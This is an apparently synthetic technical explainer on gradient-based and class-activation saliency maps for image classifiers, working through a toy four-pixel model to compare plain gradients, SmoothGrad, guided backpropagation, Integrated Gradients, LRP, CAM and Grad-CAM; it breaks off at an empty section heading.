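# Gradient and perturbation saliency maps for image classifiers, and why they explain only the classes of the end task

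## What is a saliency map, and what does it need from the model?

A saliency map is a heatmap over an image that shows which regions raised or lowered one output of a vision model. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, and the output is usually the score of one class. For a photograph that the classifier labels "dog", the map might be bright on the animal's face and dark on the lawn behind it. A bright lawn would worry a developer, because it suggests that the classifier responds to grass. "Saliency" also refers to models that predict where people look first in a picture, which are a different subject.

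*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the class saliency map to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on the score of a given class. Dozens of methods have followed, and *Concept Visualization* (Giulivi and Boracchi, 2024) calls saliency maps by far the most popular way to explain a computer vision model.

A saliency map explains only one output for one image, and it can be made without retraining or redesigning the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the underlying problem as splitting a single prediction into contributions from the features of the input (for an image, its pixels). They distinguish this from interpretability, which is how far a person can predict or audit a model from its structure, and from other kinds of explanation, such as rules or similar examples.

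### Backbone, representation and head

Most image classifiers have two parts, a large backbone followed by a head. The backbone turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the representation, which summarises the image. The head is usually a single linear layer. For each class, it has one weight for every number in the representation, and the class's score is the weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. In the network of Simonyan and colleagues, five convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and one further layer turn the image into 4,096 numbers. The final layer turns those into 1,000 scores, one for each class in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

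The division into two parts was only a way of describing that network, because a single training run on 1.2 million labelled images set the weights of both. Many current classifiers are trained in two separate steps. In the first, pretraining, someone trains a backbone at great expense on a broad collection of images. In the second, someone, often a different group, attaches a new head and trains it for the end task, a particular job with its own fixed list of classes.

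Suppose the end task is to sort photographs into cats and dogs. The developer downloads a pretrained backbone, freezes it so that its weights don't change, and trains a head with two outputs. If the representation has 512 numbers, the head has 1,024 weights and two bias terms. Training on the cat and dog photographs changes only those 1,026 values, so the backbone still produces the same 512 numbers for a given picture.

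Giulivi and Boracchi use a cat/dog classifier of this kind as their example, with CLIP as the backbone. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP's two networks, one for images and one for text, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training moves each image's representation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions, so images and text share one space. A cat/dog classifier needs only the image network, with the two-class head on top.

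DINOv3, a backbone that Meta trained on images without labels, shows how separate the two steps can be. *DINOv3* (2025) builds systems for object detection, image segmentation, depth estimation and 3D understanding on this backbone. Meta released an ImageNet head only for the largest version, so *CanViT* (2026) trained linear heads for five smaller ones. It trained them on stored representations from the backbone, without running the backbone or loading images during training. The heads matched or beat the best accuracies that the DINOv3 team had reported for these models on one version of the ImageNet test.

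*Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) froze the 7-billion-parameter version of DINOv3 and trained only a head on its 4,096-number representation of each X-ray. The head had about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 0.03% as many as the backbone. It included an intermediate layer, so a head is not always a single linear layer.

### A toy classifier

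A model with four pixels is enough to show the parts at work. Its pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the image is

x = (1, 1, 0.5, 1).

The backbone turns the four pixels into a representation of three numbers:

- h1 = min(1, x1 + x2)
- h2 = x3
- h3 = x4

So h1 grows with the first two pixels until their sum reaches 1 and then stays there, while h2 and h3 simply copy the third and fourth pixels. The head has two classes:

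- cat = 3·h1 − h2
- dog = 2·h2

For this image, x1 + x2 is 2, which the backbone caps at 1, and the representation is h = (1, 0.5, 1). The cat score is 3·1 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the dog score is 2·0.5 = 1, so the classifier predicts "cat". Neither score depends on h3.

### Logits, probabilities and gradients

The scores 2.5 and 1 are logits, the raw class scores that come straight out of the head. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and has no meaning as a percentage. To get percentages, most classifiers apply the softmax function, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

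p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_i),

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. In the toy model exp(2.5) is about 12.18 and exp(1) about 2.72, which gives a probability of 0.82 for cat and 0.18 for dog. The results are always positive and add up to 1. Each probability therefore depends on every logit, including those of the other classes.

A gradient is a list of slopes. If the third pixel brightens from 0.5 to 0.6, the cat logit falls from 2.5 to 2.4, so its slope with respect to that pixel is −1. The dog logit rises from 1 to 1.2, a slope of +2. The gradient of the cat logit with respect to the image lists its slopes for all four pixels, each for a very small change in that pixel with the others held fixed. Deep learning software computes all of these slopes in a single backward pass through the network, however many pixels there are, which is a large part of why gradients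 became popular for saliency maps.

### What an attribution method takes as input

An attribution method is a procedure that returns a saliency map. It takes a model, an image, and a choice of which model output to explain. The choice is necessary because a classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs, and a pixel can raise one of them while it lowers another, as the third pixel of the toy model does.

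*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an attribution method φ as taking a target function γ and an image x and returning φ(γ, x), one importance score for each feature of the image. The target function (in full, "explanation target function") is any rule that uses the model to compute a single number from an image. The paper's first example is the probability of the class predicted for the original image. That class stays fixed when the method alters the image, even if the altered image would get a different label. Otherwise, the method could start with the probability of "cat" and switch to that of "dog" partway through computing the map.

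Other definitions include the class. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define a map as a function of an image and a class, which suits a question such as "Why husky?". For problems with several classes, Sarpong and Commey define the function being explained as the logit of one target class. This is the usual choice, and it ties the map to one of the classes that the model's head outputs.

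The user chooses which class to explain. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the correct class as the usual target. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) mentions two conventions, using the true class where it is known and otherwise the class with the highest predicted probability. These choices differ only when the classifier is wrong. If it labels an image of a cat "dog", a map for "dog" concerns the evidence behind the mistake, while a map for "cat" concerns whatever evidence the classifier found for the right answer.

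A target function can also combine several outputs, as long as the result is one number. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of a model that predicts a cancer patient's risk of death with and without treatment. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of the treatment. Elisha and colleagues want maps for questions like "Why husky and not shih-tzu?", which they say most conventional methods do not support. In the toy model, the natural target for "why cat and not dog" is the cat logit minus the dog logit, 3·h1 − 3·h2, which is 1.5.

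A less obvious choice is whether to map the logit of a class or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the logit, since a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. They gave this reason in a related experiment, where they generated artificial images that maximise the score of a class. They also tried maximising the probability and found the resulting images less clear. In the toy model, raising the third pixel from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the cat probability from 0.82 to 0.77, and two thirds of the change in the gap between the logits comes from the rise in the dog logit. A map of the cat probability therefore partly shows how pixels affect the dog logit.

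Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, argue for using the probability in most cases, mainly because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Adding h2 to both logits of the toy model gives cat = 3·h1 and dog = 3·h2. The gap between the logits stays the same, so the probabilities are unchanged for every possible image. But the slope of the cat logit with respect to the third pixel changes from −1 to 0. Two classifiers with identical probabilities would therefore get different maps for the cat logit, one showing the third pixel as evidence against cat and the other showing it as irrelevant.

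This is a real defect of using a single logit as the target, because training fixes only the probabilities. Using the difference between two logits, or the logit of the class minus the mean of all the logits, repairs it because any shared amount cancels. The map then also depends on the other classes, as it does with probabilities. Lerma and Lucas acknowledge that probabilities have a different defect, which is that their slopes shrink towards zero when the classifier is nearly certain, because softmax flattens out. With two classes, the slope of a probability p is the slope of the gap between the logits multiplied by p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at p = 0.999. They still recommend logits for methods that suffer from this.

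*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the results of gradient-based methods fluctuated significantly between logit and probability targets. Logits gave better localisation, both for those methods and for methods that add up gradients along a path. This is a decent practical reason to stay with the logit, though it does not answer the objection about identical classifiers. Elisha and colleagues use probabilities when they test maps, arguing that these are bounded and closer to the model's actual output. Two maps may therefore differ because their targets differ, so it is worth checking the targets before attributing the difference to the methods.

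There are two main ways to make a saliency map from the chosen target function. Gradient methods use the function's slopes, so they need access to the model's parameters, as *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022) points out. Perturbation methods cover or otherwise alter parts of the image and record how the target function changes, so they only need to run the model forward. The occlusion test in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early example of a perturbation method.

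## How do gradient methods compute a map?

Gradient methods run the network forward on the image to get the value of the target function, then send a signal backward from that value through the layers to the pixels. In the oldest method, the signal is the plain gradient, which gives the slope of the target function with respect to each pixel. The resulting maps look noisy and can miss pixels that the class score depends on. Most later gradient methods try to fix one of these faults, and most of the fixes require a choice that the plain gradient does not, such as a noise level or a reference image.

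### The plain gradient

Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model. If a class score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant,

S(I) = w·I + b,

then the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters for the class. The score of a deep network is not linear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the slopes of the score at that image. The saliency map treats the slopes as if they were the weights of a linear model. Put another way, the pixels with the steepest slopes need to change least to move the score most, and Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object.

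A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, so it has three slopes. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each slope and used the largest as the pixel's saliency. A pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 gets a saliency of 0.5. Taking absolute values discards the sign, so the map doesn't distinguish pixels that would raise the score if brightened from pixels that would lower it.

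Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that taking absolute values of the slopes gave clearer pictures on ImageNet. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative slopes and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". With handwritten digits that are always white, the sign is informative and worth keeping. They also recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have such steep slopes that the rest of the map can otherwise come out almost entirely black.

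Some early evidence suggests that the bright pixels lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge and had an error rate of 46.4%, with a classifier trained only on image labels. The winner, which was trained on the positions of objects, had an error rate of 29.9%. Because a map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object, Simonyan and colleagues first used colour to grow the bright pixels into a larger region, so the error rate does not test the map alone.

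In the toy model, the gradient of the cat logit is (0, 0, −1, 0), so only the third pixel, which lowers the logit, appears in the map. Pixels 1 and 2 do not appear, although turning both black would drop the logit from 2.5 to −0.5. Their sum is well above the backbone's cap, so slightly changing either one does not affect h1. This is called saturation, where a feature has a large overall effect on the score but a slope of zero, or close to it, at the given image.

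### Gradient times input

A slope describes how a small change in a pixel would change the score. Users often want to know how much the pixel contributed to the score, and in a linear model the obvious answer is the weight multiplied by the pixel's value. Gradient times input extends this to deep networks by multiplying each pixel's slope by the pixel's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls this product a reasonable starting point because practitioners regularly inspect it when debugging linear models.

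For colour images, *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) adds the products across the channels and calls the method "linear approximation". If the pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1 has colour values of 1, 0.2 and 0.5, its score is 0.2 − 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15. The score keeps its sign, and products with opposite signs partly cancel.

For the toy model, the product is (0, 0, −0.5, 0). Saturation remains a problem because a slope of zero gives a product of zero whatever the pixel's value. Smilkov and colleagues point out that the multiplication also causes two new problems. An edge between black and white in the photograph can appear in the map even if the gradient has no edge there, so some of the added sharpness may come from the photograph. And a pixel whose value is zero always gets a score of zero. If zero encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background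 never highlights the ball, even when the classifier recognises it correctly.

Whether zero means black depends on how the developer prepares the images. Simonyan and colleagues centred their training images on zero, so zero stands for an average value in their network. Gradient times input would give a score of zero to pixels that match the average in that network.

### SmoothGrad

Plain gradient maps of photographs are usually speckled with bright pixels that look randomly chosen. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, or the gradient might fluctuate so sharply between nearly identical images that its value at any one image means little.

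They favoured the second explanation. As an example, they moved in small steps from an image to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and recorded the slopes for a single pixel. The slopes changed considerably, although the network classified every image along the way correctly.

SmoothGrad averages out these fluctuations. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and takes the mean:

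SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ M(x + ε_k),

where M is the plain gradient map and each ε_k is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, the best-looking maps came from a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and going beyond 50 copies made little visible difference. The same averaging works with other gradient methods.

Smilkov and colleagues judged SmoothGrad by eye, and on a random sample of 200 images they found its maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient maps. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that this kind of evaluation was normal at the time, and that the inventors of several gradient methods offered no quantitative evaluation. A smooth map is easier to read, but that is weak evidence that it better reflects what the network used. Smoothing removes real information if the speckle is sometimes accurate.

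SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation unless the noise is strong enough to move the image out of the flat region. In the toy model with σ = 0.2, the noise would have to lower x1 + x2 from 2 to below 1, which happens in about one of every 5,000 samples. The expected slope for pixels 1 and 2 is therefore about 0.0006, and the map is still practically (0, 0, −1, 0).

The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. Three of the toy pixels are at 1, so half of the noisy values for each are brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to such samples, with a proportion of up to 12.6%, and changes the sampling to reduce it. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses two other variants: NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds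 noise to both.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Another way to get cleaner maps is to change how the backward pass handles ReLU, the function max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional networks apply ReLU after most of their layers.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* used a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, to show which pattern in an image had activated a chosen unit inside a classifier. The deconvnet sets every other unit in the chosen unit's layer to zero and works back towards the pixels by approximately inverting each operation in turn. Max pooling, for example, keeps only the largest value in each small region. The deconvnet records where that value was (a "switch") and sends the signal back to the same place. It then applies a ReLU, which sets the signal's negative values to zero, and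 runs the layer's filters in reverse.

Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure matches the ordinary gradient at every step except the ReLU. There, the gradient blocks the signal if the ReLU's input was negative in the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet blocks it if the signal itself is negative. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which blocks the signal in either case. The table applies the three rules to four ReLUs.

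| Forward input | Backward signal | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because their network had no max pooling and therefore no switches. The deconvnet failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for this network's higher layers. They attribute this to higher-layer units responding to many different patterns, which means the backward pass needs information about the particular image. Switches normally supply that information, but guided backpropagation uses the record of which ReLUs were active. The new rule worked about equally well with and without switches, and it gave cleaner pictures than the deconvnet on a standard network with max pooling.

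Blocking negative signals removes the influence of units that lower the target, which partly explains why the pictures are so clean. But the result is no longer the gradient of the score, or a measure of any other well-defined quantity. Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was prone to failure, especially on images with a uniform background. Later tests with randomised network weights gave further reason to doubt the method.

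Neither rule fixes saturation. The cap in the toy model can be written with a ReLU, as h1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). The ReLU's input here is −1, so guided backpropagation blocks the signal to pixels 1 and 2, just as the gradient does. The deconvnet also blocks it, because the signal arriving at the ReLU is −3.

The third pixel shows that both rules can also give different maps for models that behave identically. No ReLU lies between this pixel and the cat logit, so it keeps its −1. If the developer had written h2 as ReLU(x3) instead of x3, the model would behave the same on every possible image, because pixel values are never negative. But both rules would then block the −1 and return an empty map.

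### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues aimed to fix saturation while keeping the maps independent of such details. They illustrate saturation with the one-input function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but has zero slope at x = 2.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" argues that an attribution method should meet two requirements. The first, sensitivity, compares the image with a baseline, a reference input that stands for missing information. If the two differ in only one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement. The second, implementation invariance, is that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs must get the same map.

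Their method, Integrated Gradients, doesn't rely on the slope at the image alone. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x, averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the change in that pixel:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the target function, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. With a black baseline, the image fades in from black as α increases.

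In the toy model with a black baseline, the path is (α, α, 0.5α, α). The sum of the first two pixels is 2α, which reaches the cap at α = 0.5. For the first half of the path the cat logit has a slope of 3 for each of these pixels, and for the second half a slope of 0. The average is 1.5, and multiplying by the change of 1 leaves 1.5. The slope for the third pixel is −1 throughout and the pixel changes by 0.5, which gives −0.5. The fourth pixel has no effect at any point. The map is

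(1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0),

so pixels 1 and 2 now get the credit that the plain gradient denied them.

These four scores add up to 2.5, which is the cat logit of the image (2.5) minus that of the baseline (0). The scores of all pixels always sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one pixel differs from the baseline, that pixel's score must equal the whole difference in output.

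The total is also a check on the computation. Software replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps, each with its own gradient. With five evenly spaced steps, the toy model gives 1.2 for each of the first two pixels and a total of 1.9 instead of 2.5, a sign that five steps are too few. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise developers to add steps if it is still too far off.

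Because the scores have signs, the map can show more than a location. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions fell on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, and were negative inside the spots and positive around their edges. The researchers concluded that the network responds to the boundary of a lesion.

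Every path from the baseline to the image satisfies completeness, so completeness alone does not determine the map. A path that brightens pixel 1 fully before pixel 2 gives (3, 0, −0.5, 0), which also sums to 2.5. This map is hard to defend because the two pixels are interchangeable in the model. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable pixels alike, and they claimed that no other path does so in general. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides different sets of axioms that do uniquely determine the method.

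The straight line also has practical drawbacks, and several later methods abandon it. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) builds the path step by step, bringing in the least important pixels first. In its example of a flower pot, this leaves less noise outside the pot. The paper also describes a method whose path runs from a blurred image to a sharp one instead of from dark to bright.

### Which baseline?

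Integrated Gradients multiplies by (x_i − x′_i), so a pixel identical to the baseline always gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, however much the model depends on it. In the toy image, the cat logit would be 3 if the third pixel were black and 2 if it were white. The pixel's darkness is therefore evidence for "cat", but Integrated Gradients would still give it a score of zero. Like gradient times input, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline misses the black ball.

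Changing the baseline for the original toy image changes the map completely:

| Baseline | Cat logit of the baseline | Map for "cat" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all pixels 0) | 0 | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| Mid-grey (all pixels 0.5) | 2.5 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| White (all pixels 1) | 2 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |

All three maps satisfy completeness. With the grey baseline, the first two pixels reach the cap at the start of the path and the third doesn't change, so every pixel scores zero. With the white baseline, the third pixel switches from evidence against "cat" to evidence for it. Both signs are correct, because the pixel is brighter than black and darker than white. The scores are relative to the baseline, so a reader who doesn't know the baseline can easily misread the map.

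Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's score is near zero, since the pixel scores then add up to the score of the image itself. Of the three baselines above, only black qualifies. They add that the baseline should also carry no signal. An attacker can make tiny changes to a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and a map computed from that baseline could contain traces of the manipulated photograph. They mention random noise as an alternative to black, though black may show edges more cleanly.

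Researchers have proposed other baselines, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines several of them on image classifiers. Each rests on an assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels that a black one has with black pixels. A blurred copy of the image has the problem in smooth areas such as sky, where blurring changes little.

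Averaging over many baselines avoids favouring one colour. As *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains, the scores then satisfy a slightly modified form of completeness, summing to the output for the image minus the mean output for the baselines. Averaging the black and white maps of the toy model gives (0.75, 0.75, 0, 0). These scores sum to 1.5, which is the image's output of 2.5 minus the mean of the baseline outputs, 0 and 2. The third pixel gets 0 because its scores in the two maps cancel. Expected Gradients uses images from the training data as baselines, so "missing" means "replaced by something typical". According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), this method is effective but often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. No neutral baseline seems to be available for photographs, so it is probably sensible to report the baseline and try more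 than one.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) had already proposed a way to divide a score among the pixels without a path. The method, usually shortened to LRP, treats the score as the "relevance" of the output. It distributes this relevance over the units of the layer below and repeats the step until it reaches the pixels, keeping the total the same at every layer. A positive value for a pixel counts as evidence for the class, and a negative value counts as evidence against it.

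A basic rule for the distribution is

R(i←k) = R_k · a_i·w_ik / Σ_h a_h·w_hk,

where R_k is the relevance of unit k, a_i is the output of unit i in the layer below, and w_ik is the weight of the connection between them. Each lower unit gets a share in proportion to what it fed into unit k during the forward pass. A unit that feeds several others adds up what it receives from each.

In the toy model, the output has a relevance of 2.5. In the forward pass, h1 contributed 3 to the output, h2 contributed −0.5 and h3 contributed 0, so the rule assigns them these values as their relevances. Pixels 1 and 2 contributed equally to h1 and receive 1.5 each, while pixel 3 receives the −0.5 from h2. The resulting map is (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0), the same as that of Integrated Gradients with a black baseline. The rule works despite saturation because it uses each unit's contribution rather than the slope of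 the cap.

This agreement depends on how the developer wrote the model. If h1 is written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU outputs 0 for this image and the constant 1 supplies all of h1. When constants count as inputs, the rule assigns the whole relevance of 3 to the constant and none to pixels 1 and 2. Sundararajan and colleagues criticise LRP for this failure of implementation invariance, with an example of two equivalent networks that have different LRP maps. The objection is strong if the aim is to explain the function that the model computes. It is weaker if the aim is to trace how one particular network arrives at its score, since the network's structure is then part of what needs explaining.

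Bach and colleagues note that keeping the total constant does not guarantee a sensible map. One of their example rules preserves the total but gives every input a score with the same sign as the prediction, so evidence against the class can never appear. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can meet.

The basic rule also breaks down when the sum in the denominator is zero or close to it. The ε-rule makes the division stable by adding a small constant ε, with the same sign as the sum, to the denominator. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies it with ε = 1 to the fully connected final layer of a classifier for tissue images, and uses a different rule for the convolutional layers. With ε = 1 in the toy head, h1 and h2 would receive about 2.14 and −0.36, a total of 1.79 instead of 2.5, so part of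 the relevance is lost.

### Cost, and use on current models

The methods differ greatly in cost.

| Method | Forward and backward passes | Toy map for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 of each | (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Gradient times input | 1 of each | (0, 0, −0.5, 0) |
| SmoothGrad | about 50 of each | about (0, 0, −1, 0) |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 1 of each, with altered ReLU rules | (0, 0, −1, 0) or empty |
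| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | usually 20–300 of each | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0) |
| LRP, basic rule | 1 of each, with altered rules for all layers | (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, 0) or (0, 0, −0.5, 0) |

Combining methods multiplies the number of passes through the network. Smoothing Integrated Gradients with 50 noisy copies and 50 steps per copy takes 2,500 forward and 2,500 backward passes, which is a lot of computation for a backbone with billions of parameters.

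Most large backbones of 2025 and 2026, including the largest version of DINOv3, are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses attention layers to exchange information between them. The plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only the slopes of the target function, so they run on these models without modification. Guided backpropagation and the deconvnet work poorly on them because their special rules are for ReLU, which vision transformers mostly replace with smoother functions. LRP needs a rule for every type of layer, so a developer has to add rules for attention and normalisation before using it.

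Researchers are still developing Integrated Gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) keeps the baseline and the completeness property but replaces the straight line with a different path. Such a change can remove the guarantee that interchangeable pixels get equal scores. Recent work on SmoothGrad changes how the method draws its noisy samples but keeps the averaging the same. Grad-CAM, another popular method, follows gradients back only to a late layer of the network, not all the way to the pixels.

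## How do class activation maps work?

Class activation maps come from a late layer of the network instead of from the pixels. By that layer, a convolutional network has turned the image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, one for each channel. Each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as snouts or wheels, and each cell of its feature map records how strongly that pattern is present in the corresponding part of the image. A class activation map is a weighted sum of the feature maps, enlarged to the size of the image. The methods in this family differ mainly in how they get the weights.

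### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that have only two steps between the last feature maps and the class scores. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, which leaves one number per channel. These numbers are the representation, and a linear head turns them into logits. If each feature map has Z cells, A^k_ij is the value of channel k in cell (i, j), and w_k^c is the head's weight for channel k and class c, then the logit is

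S_c = Σ_k w_k^c · (1/Z) Σ_ij A^k_ij.

Both steps are linear, so the two sums can swap places:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ( Σ_k w_k^c · A^k_ij ).

The part in brackets has one value for each cell, and this grid is the class activation map, or CAM:

M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c · A^k_ij.

The class's logit equals the mean of the map's cells plus the head's bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero. A channel whose weight for the class is zero adds nothing to the map, however active it is.

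Suppose a network's last layer has two channels with 2×2 feature maps. Channel A has a 1 in the top-left cell, channel B has a 2 in the bottom-right cell, and all other cells are 0. The head's weights for "cat" are 4 for A and −1 for B. The channel averages are 0.25 and 0.5, so the cat logit is 4·0.25 − 1·0.5 = 0.5. The class activation map for "cat" has 4 in the top-left cell, −2 in the bottom-right cell, and 0 in the other two, so its mean equals the logit, 0.5.

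In the ImageNet localisation challenge, boxes drawn from these maps had an error rate of 42.9%, or 37.1% with a more elaborate rule for choosing boxes, compared with 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps. The resolution of the grid probably explains much of this improvement. On the validation images, CAM had an error rate of 49.3% with the standard GoogLeNet, whose last grid is 7×7, compared with 50.6% for gradient maps on the same network. CAM's error rate fell to 43.0% only when Zhou and colleagues removed some of the later layers to get a 14×14 grid.

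### Grad-CAM

CAM works only for networks that end in pooling and a linear head. To use it on other networks, Zhou and colleagues had to cut off the final layers, add new ones and retrain on 1.3 million images, usually at a cost of 1–2 percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made this unnecessary by taking the weights from gradients. Their method runs the network forward, sends a signal back from the class's logit y_c as far as the chosen layer, and averages the slopes over each feature map:

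α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij.

The map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with a ReLU to remove negative values:

L_c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c · A^k ).

In the 2×2 example, raising any one cell of channel A raises the channel's average by a quarter as much. The head multiplies that by 4, so the slope of the class score is 1 for every cell in channel A. For channel B, the slope is −0.25. The Grad-CAM weights are therefore 1 and −0.25, and the weighted sum has 1 in the top-left cell and −0.5 in the bottom-right. The ReLU turns the −0.5 into 0, so only the top-left cell is nonzero in the final map.

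*Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) shows that Grad-CAM's weights are the head's weights divided by the number of cells in every network that ends in pooling and a linear head. This constant factor disappears when software rescales the map for display, so Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM wherever CAM is possible, apart from the ReLU.

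Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because they wanted only the features that raise the class's score, and negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class and located objects less well. But the ReLU also hides information. In the example, it makes the bottom-right cell look the same as the two empty cells, although that cell cuts the cat logit from 1 to 0.5. Reversing the sign of the gradients changes the weights to −1 and 0.25, and the bottom-right cell is then the only positive one. Selvaraju and colleagues use such maps to show which regions, if removed, would make the model more confident in the class.

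On the VGG-16 network, Grad-CAM and CAM located objects about equally well. Grad-CAM did slightly better when only the top predicted class counted, while CAM did slightly better when the top five counted. However, the network rebuilt for CAM had a classification error rate about 3 percentage points higher than the original.

Grad-CAM also helped reveal gender bias in the training images for a small end task. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. Its accuracy was only 82% on a more balanced test set. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the training pictures of doctors showed men, while 93% of the pictures of nurses showed women. After they added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy rose to 90%.

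Grad-CAM works with any target function that has a gradient. Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to a model that answers questions about pictures, and mapped two possible answers to a question about the colour of a fire hydrant. The map for "red" covered the hydrant's red lower part, and the map for "yellow" covered its yellow cap.

### Why the maps are coarse

For an image of 224×224 pixels, the last feature maps of VGG-16 are 14×14, so each cell corresponds to a block of 16×16 pixels. Software enlarges the Grad-CAM map by interpolating between neighbouring cells, which produces smooth blobs, but the map still contains only 196 values. So a blob that extends slightly beyond an animal's outline is not evidence that the background influenced the classification.

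Earlier layers have finer grids, but their channels respond to simpler patterns, such as edges and textures, that many classes share. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM distinguished classes much less well in shallower layers, so they chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise. For finer detail, they multiplied the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. For "tiger cat", it highlights the stripes. This detail comes entirely from guided backpropagation, so it is no more trustworthy than that method.

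### Changing how the gradients are used

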